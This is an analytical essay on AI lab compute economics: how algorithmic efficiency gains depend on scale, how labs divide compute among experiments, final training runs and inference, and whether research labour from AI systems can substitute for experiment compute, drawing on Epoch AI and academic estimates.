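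Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to early Transformers increased efficiency by a factor of 352. Growing parameters and training data equally, as Chinchilla's developers recommended, added a factor of 3.7. The earlier Kaplan rule put more of any extra compute into parameters, a mistake that matters more as models grow. All the other inventions they counted added a combined factor of only 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360, and the two changes whose benefit depends on scale account for 88% of the doublings in efficiency. Over eleven years, that total is equivalent to 2.1 times a year, compared with 2.5 for the full 22,000.

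The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and the total is very sensitive to the slopes. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even if the lines still pass through the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling them, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. However, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in all of the paper's sensitivity tests.

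Scale dependence could also be more common than they assumed. They treated mixture of experts as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later papers that report gains of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP, rising with compute in both cases. The estimates differ, but both suggest that the 2.6 for other inventions is too low for large models.

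If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but relative to ordinary Transformers it stays at a constant factor of 2, with no yearly growth. The series involves no new inventions, so the whole 63% comes from training larger models.

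### What cheap experiments can miss

Suppose a new method is twice as efficient as the old one at the size of a lab's final run, and its advantage depends on scale as strongly as the Transformer's did. In a test a thousandth of that size, the advantage is smaller by a factor of 1,000^0.28, or about 7. The new method then looks about 3.5 times less efficient, and the team will probably drop it. The two methods break even at about a twelfth of the final run's size, so only a larger test would show a benefit. This may be one reason most of OpenAI's experiment compute seems to have gone to fairly large runs.

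The opposite mistake is also common. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, said many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

A lab can reduce both risks by training each method at several small sizes and comparing slopes. This shows whether the new method improves faster with size, even while it is still behind. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight Nvidia V100s, an older type of chip, and that was enough to show that Transformers scale better than LSTMs. Small experiments can therefore show that a method is promising, but they give only a rough idea of how much it will help in a final run. Every method also needs its own set of runs, with the learning rate tuned at each size.

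Growing compute budgets make such discoveries easier and more valuable. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale, so researchers would need less skill to notice the advantage. A lab with ten times the compute can also run more experiments, including large ones that can reveal things no small experiment could.

Scale dependence also means that some of the gains attributed to experiments came partly from larger final runs. Forethought uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, in which efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7, so roughly half of the doublings needed larger runs. If the same were true of a sixfold annual gain, the annual gain at constant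 compute would be about 2.5-fold (the square root of 6). The doublings that needed larger runs still needed the experiments too, because a lab without the Transformer would have gained nothing from it at any scale. But anyone who divides the full gain by discovery compute will overestimate what a lab could achieve with experiments alone.

### Data, distillation and post-training

Most of the gain may have come from better data. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text collection. Prediction error is hard to use for comparing collections, because it depends on the text being predicted. Patel and Han instead scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They compared the GPT-2 recipe of 2019 with that of Ai2's OLMo 2. For data, they compared web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted with a much larger collection, made by training a classifier to pick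 out useful text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The combined gain was only about 15-fold (1.57 to the sixth power), less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that data mattered more, though he thought true algorithmic progress was starting to contribute more. Estimates that compare released models by benchmark score include the gains from data, but people tend to attribute the whole gain to better algorithms. This matters here because labs get better data both through experiments and by paying outside companies and experts, and that outside spending isn't discovery compute. The effect of filtering data may also shrink with scale. Patel and Han expect mediocre text to hurt large models less than small ones, and Forethought cites a paper that found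 that no filtering at all works best with enough compute.

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher, and it makes efficiency look better when the teacher's compute isn't counted. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT and took about 3% of the compute, an apparent 33-fold gain. Counting BERT's training brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute, which is no gain. If ten such models shared one teacher, each would account for 13%, a gain of about 8-fold. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason, but outsiders don't always know which models are distilled. Using unreleased teachers and synthetic data can move compute from final runs into discovery, which raises both measured efficiency and the ratio of experiments to final runs.

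Post-training is the largest gap in these measurements. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI's trends page. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar change on three of four measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. The fourth showed no acceleration. Nobody outside the labs can turn this faster progress into a yearly efficiency gain, because labs publish little about how much compute post-training takes. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which a measure of training compute leaves out.

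### Efficiency gained per unit of discovery compute

No public estimate shows how much efficiency a lab gains per unit of discovery compute. Efficiency estimates mostly cover the whole field, while estimates of discovery compute cover single companies, usually for one year. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide R&D spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, partly because estimates of the returns to research effort depend on that split.

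A rough calculation shows how little the public numbers can settle. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on discovery compute in 2024. Because efficiency gains multiply, it makes sense to count them in doublings:

| Assumed yearly gain | Doublings | Discovery compute per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 0.65 | $6.9bn |
| 3 | 1.6 | $2.8bn |
| 6 | 2.6 | $1.7bn |
| 10 | 3.3 | $1.4bn |

Even the fivefold range in the last column is too narrow. The calculation credits OpenAI with the whole field's progress, including what OpenAI learned from others. It also leaves out the work of OpenAI's researchers and assumes that experiments produce gains in the year OpenAI runs them. Some of the $4.5 billion went to video models, safety research and other work that wasn't meant to make language models more efficient.

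A lab could produce a much better figure from its own records:

1. Keep last year's complete recipe, including its data and post-training, and choose a set of tests that neither recipe aimed at.
2. Train models with the old and new recipes at several sizes, and find the compute each needs to reach the same scores.
3. Convert the ratio into doublings at each size, to show how much of the gain depends on scale.
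4. Add up the discovery compute used between the two recipes, including synthetic data, unreleased teachers and AI agents that do research.
5. Divide the doublings by that compute.

The second step takes the most compute. If the new recipe is four times as efficient, using the old recipe to match a finished model takes four times that model's compute. A lab would therefore probably stop at a tenth of full size or less and estimate the rest from the slope.

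Outsiders could try this with Ai2's open models. Developing Olmo 3 took 6.85 million chip-hours. If its recipe needed a quarter of the compute of the previous one, that would be two doublings of efficiency, at about 3.4 million chip-hours each. This figure would underestimate the compute a frontier lab needs per doubling, since Ai2 could build on other developers' published findings.

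## Working out how much experimenting pays

A lab runs experiments to make its final runs and its answers to customers cheaper or better. If experiments only lowered costs, a short calculation would give the best ratio of discovery to deployment. The calculation below uses invented numbers and leaves out too much to measure any real lab's returns, but it helps interpret the observed ratios.

Suppose a lab has a fixed amount of work to deploy, which would cost D at its present efficiency. Spending E on discovery multiplies efficiency by E^ε, so the work then costs D/E^ε. The exponent ε (epsilon) measures how well experimenting pays. At ε = 0.5, the lab must quadruple discovery spending to double efficiency, while at ε = 2, doubling discovery spending quadruples efficiency. The lab wants the lowest total:

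total cost = E + D/E^ε

Raising E by 1% costs 1% of discovery spending and saves about ε% of deployment spending. The lab should keep adding experiments until the cost equals the saving, which happens when

E = ε × D/E^ε

The best discovery spending is therefore ε times deployment spending. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives the same answer. With D at 2,000 units:

| ε | Discovery | Deployment | Total | Discovery ÷ deployment |
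|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 283 | 333 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 300 (lowest) | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 141 | 341 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 31 | 39 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15.9 | 7.9 | 23.8 (lowest) | 2 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 34 | 16 |

Steeper returns to experiments raise the best ratio but lower the amount of compute worth using on experiments from 100 units to about 16, because a few experiments remove most of the compute needed for deployment.

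### What a ratio of 2 would mean

OpenAI's ratio of discovery to deployment was about 2 in 2024. Under the rule, doubling its experiments would have cut the cost of everything it deployed to a quarter, and a tenfold increase would have cut it to a hundredth. Those are very steep returns. The ratio then fell to about 0.8 in 2025, and returns to research are unlikely to have changed that much in a year. OpenAI more likely had other reasons to experiment.

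One problem is that discoveries pay off in later models. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on inference in 2025 and perhaps $0.8 billion on final runs. Dividing its $4.5 billion of discovery compute in 2024 by that $8.8 billion gives a ratio of only 0.5. Any fast-growing lab has the same problem. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. If a lab's deployment spending quadruples every year, dividing discovery compute by the same year's deployment gives a ratio four times as high as dividing it by the following year's.

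The rule also leaves out revenue from better capabilities. Suppose better models let a lab charge more for the same work, so that revenue rises in proportion to E^η. The best discovery spending is then ε times deployment spending plus η times revenue. Anthropic earned about $4.5 billion in 2025. If final runs took a tenth of its R&D compute that year, it spent about $3.7 billion on discovery and $3.1 billion on deployment. With ε at 0.5, cost savings would justify only $1.6 billion of the discovery spending. The other $2.1 billion would be worth spending if η were about 0.47, which means that doubling discovery spending would raise revenue by nearly 40%.

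Cheaper answers may also attract more customers, but this doesn't change the best ratio of discovery to deployment spending. A 1% gain in efficiency still saves 1% of whatever the lab spends on deployment, so the best amount to spend on discovery grows in proportion to deployment spending.

Competition can raise or lower a lab's spending on discovery. A lab that falls behind may lose all its customers, which makes too little research riskier than the rule implies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to build self-improving AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. But rivals can also copy a lab's discoveries, which reduces the lab's reward for making them.

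### A larger final run or cheaper answers

A lab also has to divide its deployment compute between final training runs and inference. Extra training can reduce the compute needed for inference, because a better model needs fewer attempts to get an answer right or a small model trained for longer can match a larger one. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts with a lab that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference. If ten times the training compute let the lab get the same quality with a tenth of the inference compute, it could use 10 zettaFLOP for each, and its total would fall from 101 to 20.

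More generally, if multiplying training compute by 10^β allows the lab to divide inference compute by 10^α, training should get α ÷ (α + β) of total compute. This is the earlier rule with training in place of discovery and α/β in place of ε. With α = 2 and β = 1, training should get two thirds. A lab that splits 300 zettaFLOP evenly could raise training by 26% and cut inference by 37%, reducing its total to 283 zettaFLOP. If it started with 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same percentage changes would raise the total to 315.

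Epoch AI takes its evidence from a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson, which estimated how far several techniques can shift compute from one use to the other. Applying the formula to the full range of each technique gives these shares:

| Technique | Change in training compute | Opposite change in inference compute | Best share for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model for longer | 16-fold | 5-fold | 37% |
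| Searching ahead in games | 40-fold | 40-fold | 50% |
| Pruning (removing parameters that matter little) | 10-fold | 10-fold | 50% |
| Many attempts, with answers that are costly to check | 10-fold | 28-fold | 59% |
| Many attempts, with answers that are cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 67% |

These are averages over each range, and the exchange rate at the point where a lab operates could differ. The shares are still close enough together to support Epoch AI's conclusion that training and inference should use roughly the same amount of compute.

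*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example with reasoning models. On a set of hard science questions, a model trained with a tenth of another's compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score the other reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, though MIRI gives the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. A model trained with less compute usually also has fewer parameters, so each token takes less compute. If parameters shrink with the square root of training compute, inference compute rises only 4.5-fold, and the best share for training is about 40%.

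OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025 was between inference and all R&D compute, so it supports the prediction less directly than it seems to. Final runs alone probably got about 9% of OpenAI's deployment spending, far below any share in the table. The even split may still make sense if experiments grow in proportion to the final run, as they might when a lab has to test its methods near full size. Each extra dollar of final training would then require about nine dollars of experiments, so the lab should balance its whole R&D compute against inference, and an even split would be about right. The match could also be a coincidence, since OpenAI spent 2.8 times as much on R&D compute as on inference in 2024.

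Epoch AI notes that the trade-off often works over only a few orders of magnitude, after which moving more compute in the same direction achieves less and less. A lab also has to choose the size of a final run before it knows how many customers the model will attract.

### Why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Every earlier generation had taken more than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the change to post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Researchers then learned to train models to reason, and Epoch AI estimates that this gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example,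 a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need only $20 million and $2 million.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and probably got a better model. But it would have needed more post-training data than it had, and more tests on large models, which are slow and expensive to run through practice tasks. It was also under time pressure because Anthropic's models were better at coding. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could. The smaller model was also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

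Chips were also scarce. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports Josh You's estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Continuing the earlier trend would have meant a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which takes about 325,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilization. The article also cites an estimate that 44% of the compute went to inference, which would have left only 280,000 chips for all research and training.

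OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $8 billion or $9 billion in 2025. A saving of $180 million on a final run is too small to explain the extra experimenting. OpenAI must have expected larger gains from better models or cheaper inference, and of these the cost-minimizing rule counts only the inference savings.

Epoch AI expected the change to be temporary. It cited an estimate that labs could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If post-training started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and further growth would then greatly increase the compute needed for the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Larger final runs would lower the ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute unless experiments grew as fast.

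### Whether followers can skip the experiments

A lab behind the leaders can learn from their papers, their models' behaviour, rumours, or just knowing that something is possible. Denain and Wu reason that such a lab should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its R&D compute on final runs (the catch-up hypothesis).

The hypothesis holds only if copied knowledge replaces experiments that the follower would otherwise run. In the example with ε = 0.5, suppose first that copied methods double a follower's efficiency however much it spends on discovery. Its optimal discovery spending falls from 100 to 63 and its deployment spending falls from 200 to 126, so the ratio of discovery to deployment spending stays at 0.5. If copying instead replaces 50 units of the follower's own experiments, the follower spends only 50 on discovery and still needs 200 for deployment, so the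 ratio halves to 0.25.

MiniMax fits the hypothesis, since final training runs took 22.6% of its R&D compute, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Anthropic has also accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's share was 12.3%, much closer to OpenAI's. Z.ai may also have trained on Claude's output. The company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 model often calls itself Claude, though the model could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

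Three companies are too few to settle the question, because even if final-run shares were unrelated to catching up, the leader would have the lowest of the three shares one time in three. The error ranges overlap, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model. The OpenAI figure is also from an earlier year, before reasoning models changed how labs used their compute.

In April 2026 Epoch AI approached the question differently, by asking whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up for it. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The analysis considers three ways to close the gap:

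- **Inventing better methods.** A shortage of chips encourages labs to look for savings, and DeepSeek has found several. But labs with more compute can test ideas at larger sizes, and they can pay more for researchers.
- **Copying methods.** Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Copying takes time, though, and the leaders can copy back.
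- **Training on the leaders' outputs.** Epoch AI thinks this may reduce the compute needed several-fold, though the evidence is patchy. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe.

Epoch AI guesses that training on another model's outputs narrows a tenfold gap but doesn't close it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics test, while a smaller model distilled from it, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well on many kinds of task.

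Followers catch up quickly. Epoch AI found that the best models with downloadable weights, many of them from companies with less compute, were on average four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the time these models take to match the first closed model of a generation has halved with each generation. But catching up quickly can still take a lot of compute, since MiniMax and Z.ai had to run many experiments of their own.

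### What is moving the ratio now

Rising customer demand lowers the ratio of discovery to deployment, especially when a lab can't get more chips. A lab that divides 100 units of compute evenly has a ratio of 1. If demand rises by 20% and the lab meets it in full with the same chips, deployment uses 60 units, experiments get 40, and the ratio falls to 0.67. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion that year.

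Labs can limit customers' use instead. Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026) reports that Anthropic began metering tokens at busy hours and that OpenAI dropped its video model Sora partly to free up compute. Research can be worth losing a lot of sales. By Downing's figures, Anthropic brought in at least $5.40 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If it could have sold more at the same prices, each dollar of compute it kept for research cost it that much in sales. The actual loss was probably smaller, since extra tokens for a customer on a flat subscription bring in no revenue.

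Newer chips relieve some of this pressure. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a lab used half its chips for inference and its capacity grew at the same rates, it would need only 28% of its chips for inference a year later if demand had grown 2.6-fold. Demand would have to grow 4.6-fold for inference to still need half the chips.

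Distillation can raise or lower the ratio. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as common in the post-training of this year's frontier models. The compute used to train an unreleased teacher counts as discovery, and the small model trained from it makes inference cheaper, so the ratio rises. The ratio is more likely to fall for a follower that trains on another company's outputs, because the other company has paid for the teacher.

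AI systems that run experiments add directly to discovery compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and EconoTimes reports that this work took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July. Whether these systems also raise the best ratio depends on how they help. If they made every experiment twice as informative, a lab would learn more from the same compute, but under the rule its best ratio would stay at ε. The ratio would rise if they slowed diminishing returns, for example by finding useful experiments after people had run out of good ideas. If that raised ε from 0.5 to 0.75, the best share of compute for discovery would rise from 33% to 43%.

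## Estimating how far research labour can replace experiment compute

AI systems that do research give a lab more research labour but no extra chips for experiments. How much they speed up research depends on how well thinking and coding can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists study this kind of question with a production function, a formula that gives the output from a mix of inputs. Here the inputs are research labour (L) and experiment compute (K), both measured as multiples of what the lab has today. The output is the pace at which the lab's algorithms improve, with today's pace set to 1. The calculations below hold experiment compute fixed and ignore the chips needed to run the AI systems themselves.

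### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can replace another. If salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimizes its costs increases its compute per researcher by σ%. METR researcher Kwa (2026) compares low-σ inputs to left and right shoes, and high-σ inputs to butter and margarine.

A value of σ applies only to one pair of inputs, so values for other pairs don't measure how well labour replaces experiments. Kwa, for example, infers that σ is probably at least 0.5 between coding and a researcher's other work, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes a value below 1 between different research tasks.

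The simplest production function, Cobb-Douglas, has σ = 1:

pace = L^w × K^(1 − w)

The labour weight w is the percentage by which progress speeds up when labour rises by 1%. For other values of σ, economists use the constant-elasticity (CES) form:

pace = [w × L^ρ + (1 − w) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Suppose a lab gets ten times the labour, w is 0.55 and σ is 0.5. Then ρ is −1, and the pace is 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ 10 + 0.45), or 1.98. The same calculation for other values gives:

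| σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 45 | none |
| 2.5 | 5.0 | 380 | none |

When σ is below 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the pace can't exceed (1 − w)^(1/ρ). The benefit of adding labour falls long before the pace reaches that ceiling. At σ = 0.5, a 1% increase in labour raises the pace by 0.55% at the start, but by only 0.11% after labour has grown tenfold.

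For a tenfold increase in research labour, the labour weight matters as much as σ. With σ fixed at 1, a weight of 0.3 gives a pace of 2.0 and a weight of 0.7 gives 5.0, the same range as between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2.5. For a thousandfold increase, σ matters far more than the weight. A leading lab would get about that increase if it went from thousands of researchers to the millions that Chan and colleagues think its chips could support.

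### What labs' spending shows about the labour weight

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the labour weight can be calculated from a lab's spending if the lab minimizes its costs. Suppose such a lab spends $40 million on researchers and $60 million on experiments. One percent more labour costs $400,000, and one percent more compute costs $600,000. Because the lab minimizes its costs, the last dollar spent on either input adds the same amount of progress, so the two increases speed up progress in the ratio 4 to 6. If doubling both inputs doubles the pace of progress, raising both by 1% raises the pace by 1%, of which labour contributes 0.4 percentage points. The labour weight is therefore 0.4, which equals labour's share of the spending.

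Epoch AI's spending figures for 2025 give these weights:

| Company | Using all R&D compute | Without final runs | Pace with 10 times the labour, at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.41 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| MiniMax | 0.25 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| Z.ai | 0.28 | 0.31 | 2.0 |

The second column excludes compute for final training runs, which isn't an input to research. It uses the final-run shares estimated earlier for the Chinese companies and assumes 10% for Anthropic. The speedup in this column depends on the ratio of experiments to final runs. If Anthropic had spent one dollar on experiments for every three on final runs, its labour weight would be 0.74, and ten times the labour would speed up its research by a factor of 5.5 instead of 2.8.

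With the narrower estimate of Anthropic's personnel costs, just under $2 billion, labour's weight falls to about 0.35. It has probably fallen further since then. If two thirds of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was for R&D, and final runs took a tenth of that R&D portion, labour's weight was about 0.22, even counting salespeople as researchers.

Cost shares can also mislead because labs can't always buy as many chips as they want. When they can't, an extra dollar of compute would bring more progress than an extra dollar of salary, so the true labour weight would be lower than labour's share of spending. A shortage of excellent researchers has the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues argue that a lab's spending is informative even if the lab doesn't minimize its costs, since it reflects what the lab believes about the value of each input.

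*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives labour a much higher weight, 0.7, for technological research in general, based on American data in which labour accounts for about 70% of R&D spending. AI labs are unusual in spending much more on equipment than on people, so 0.7 is a poor default for them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models, which is closer to the company figures.

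A single year of accounts is enough to estimate the weight but not σ, because every row of the first table starts from the same inputs and weight, and the rows differ only once the lab has more labour.

### The dispute over doubling the pace of progress

Ryan Greenblatt proposes a labour weight of 0.55 in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He chose the number by judgement rather than deriving it from spending data. He also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and he trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30 times. He measures labour by "serial labor acceleration", which is how many times faster all employees would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it.

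Greenblatt also separates research from AI progress as a whole. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which extra labour doesn't speed up directly. If staff work four times as fast, the calculation is:

1. Research speeds up by 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times.
2. AI progress as a whole speeds up by 2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times.

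To double AI progress, research must go 2.5 times as fast, which takes an acceleration of about 5.3. Across Greenblatt's range of weights, the required acceleration is between 3.7 and 21.

Anthropic's estimate of the productivity gain needed to double the pace of AI progress is far higher. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic described a survey in which technical staff put their productivity gain at about 4 times on average. It estimated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold and that doubling it would take "roughly an order of magnitude" more uplift, which implies a productivity gain of about 40 times. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 40-fold acceleration of research labour would make AI progress over five times as fast.

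| Source | What doubles | Staff uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, using Greenblatt's weight | Research progress | 3.5 |
| Redwood Research | AI progress as a whole | 5.3 |
| AI Futures Project, according to Redwood Research | AI progress as a whole | about 8 |
| Anthropic | AI progress as a whole | about 40 |

Anthropic hasn't published the elasticity behind its figure, but if a 40-fold uplift makes research 2.5 times as fast, the labour weight is about 0.25. That is close to labour's share of costs at MiniMax and Z.ai, and at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 is above all of these. His doubts about the 40-fold figure are therefore weaker than they first appear, at least if labs' spending is a good guide to what helps them.

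Part of the disagreement is about what "uplift" means. An engineer may finish today's tasks four times as fast with AI, but some of those tasks are low-value ones the engineer would have skipped without it. Hiring four times as many people also helps less than having everyone work four times as fast. Greenblatt's guess for the serial acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55 times, which in his formula speeds up AI progress by 18%. If staff answers of 4 corresponded to a serial acceleration of 1.55, a survey answer of 40 would also correspond to much less than 40.

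None of these figures includes compute growth. Kwa calculates that tripling compute each year, at a weight of 0.45, speeds up research by about 1.6 times a year without help from AI labour. If compute grew eightfold over two years while labour uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast, compared with twice as fast from the labour uplift alone.

### Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure σ

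Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how labs responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff. Their paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, covers DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. If each lab chose the cheapest mix of inputs, the CES formula implies a straight-line relationship:

ln(research compute ÷ employees) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

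Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute. If compute per employee also rises tenfold, σ is 1. If it rises 380-fold, σ is about 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu had to assemble most of the data from indirect evidence:

| Quantity | How they estimated it |
|---|---|
| Employees | Headcounts from the data company PitchBook, with research and other staff combined |
| Wages | Financial statements for DeepMind to 2023 and OpenAI to 2018; otherwise job advertisements, salary websites, visa records and news reports |
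| Price of compute | Cloud rental prices for the chips each lab was probably using |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for the year's models, or the previous year's total if the lab released no major model |
| Research compute | One third of training compute, for every lab in every year |

The regression gave σ = 2.58, so labour and compute seemed to be strong substitutes. In this version of the model, a team needs the same amount of compute for research whether the lab's best model is GPT-2 or GPT-4.

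Their alternative version replaces research compute with the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models:

number of experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

The fraction is the ratio of experiments to final runs. The factor x reflects how small a useful test can be, and is 1,000 if runs a thousandth of full size are enough. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

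Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought far more of it per employee. If a unit of compute is always equally useful, labs appear to have switched to the cheaper input. But the largest training runs grew so much that the cost of one experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that staff couldn't replace it. Prices, model sizes and compute per employee all changed together for a decade, so a few dozen observations aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

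Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Sample or method | σ, compute as the input | σ, near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusting for what drives wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

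Better researchers may both earn more and make better use of chips, which could look like substitution. For the last row, Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the wage differences that follows local pay for skilled workers.

They describe the checks as qualitatively similar to the main result, but the estimates in the first column are less stable than that suggests. The estimate of 0.89 is below 1, so it implies a ceiling on how fast progress can become, but with a labour weight of 0.55 that ceiling is almost 800 times the original speed. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be 1 or less.

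The assumption about research compute is a bigger problem for the second column. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. The estimate then depends entirely on how headcounts moved with wages, compute prices and the size of training runs. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be "badly wrong" for this reason. The equation explains 98% of the variation, but this apparently excellent fit is partly automatic because training compute is on both sides.

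The assumption that experiments used a third as much compute as final runs also conflicts with the later estimate that they used about nine times as much at OpenAI in 2024. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout the data, the estimate of σ wouldn't change, because the error would only shift the constant in the equation. But if the true ratio rose from a third to 9 while wages rose a hundredfold relative to compute prices, the estimate of 2.58 would be too low by about 0.7.

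The model with plain compute has better data behind it, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression would not change σ. Instead, σ falls from 2.58 to about zero. The drop is a reason to take near-frontier experiments seriously, but not to trust the estimate of zero. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### The case for a bottleneck

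Sceptics of a software-driven intelligence explosion argue that extra AI researchers would add little once every chip was running a well-designed experiment. As the easy discoveries ran out, they say, each new one would need more experiments, and progress would slow.

Economic studies seem to support this. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson quotes an Epoch AI article that uses an estimate of σ = 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights on labour and compute, that gives a ceiling of about 6 times today's pace. Davidson reports that estimates from across the economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

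Davidson gives several reasons not to apply those estimates to AI research. They mostly come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while automated research could raise it by a factor of thousands. They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. They also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize around the input they have most of. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganize a lab in days or weeks. That may be too optimistic, since the lab would still need experiments to test whether its new way of doing research worked.

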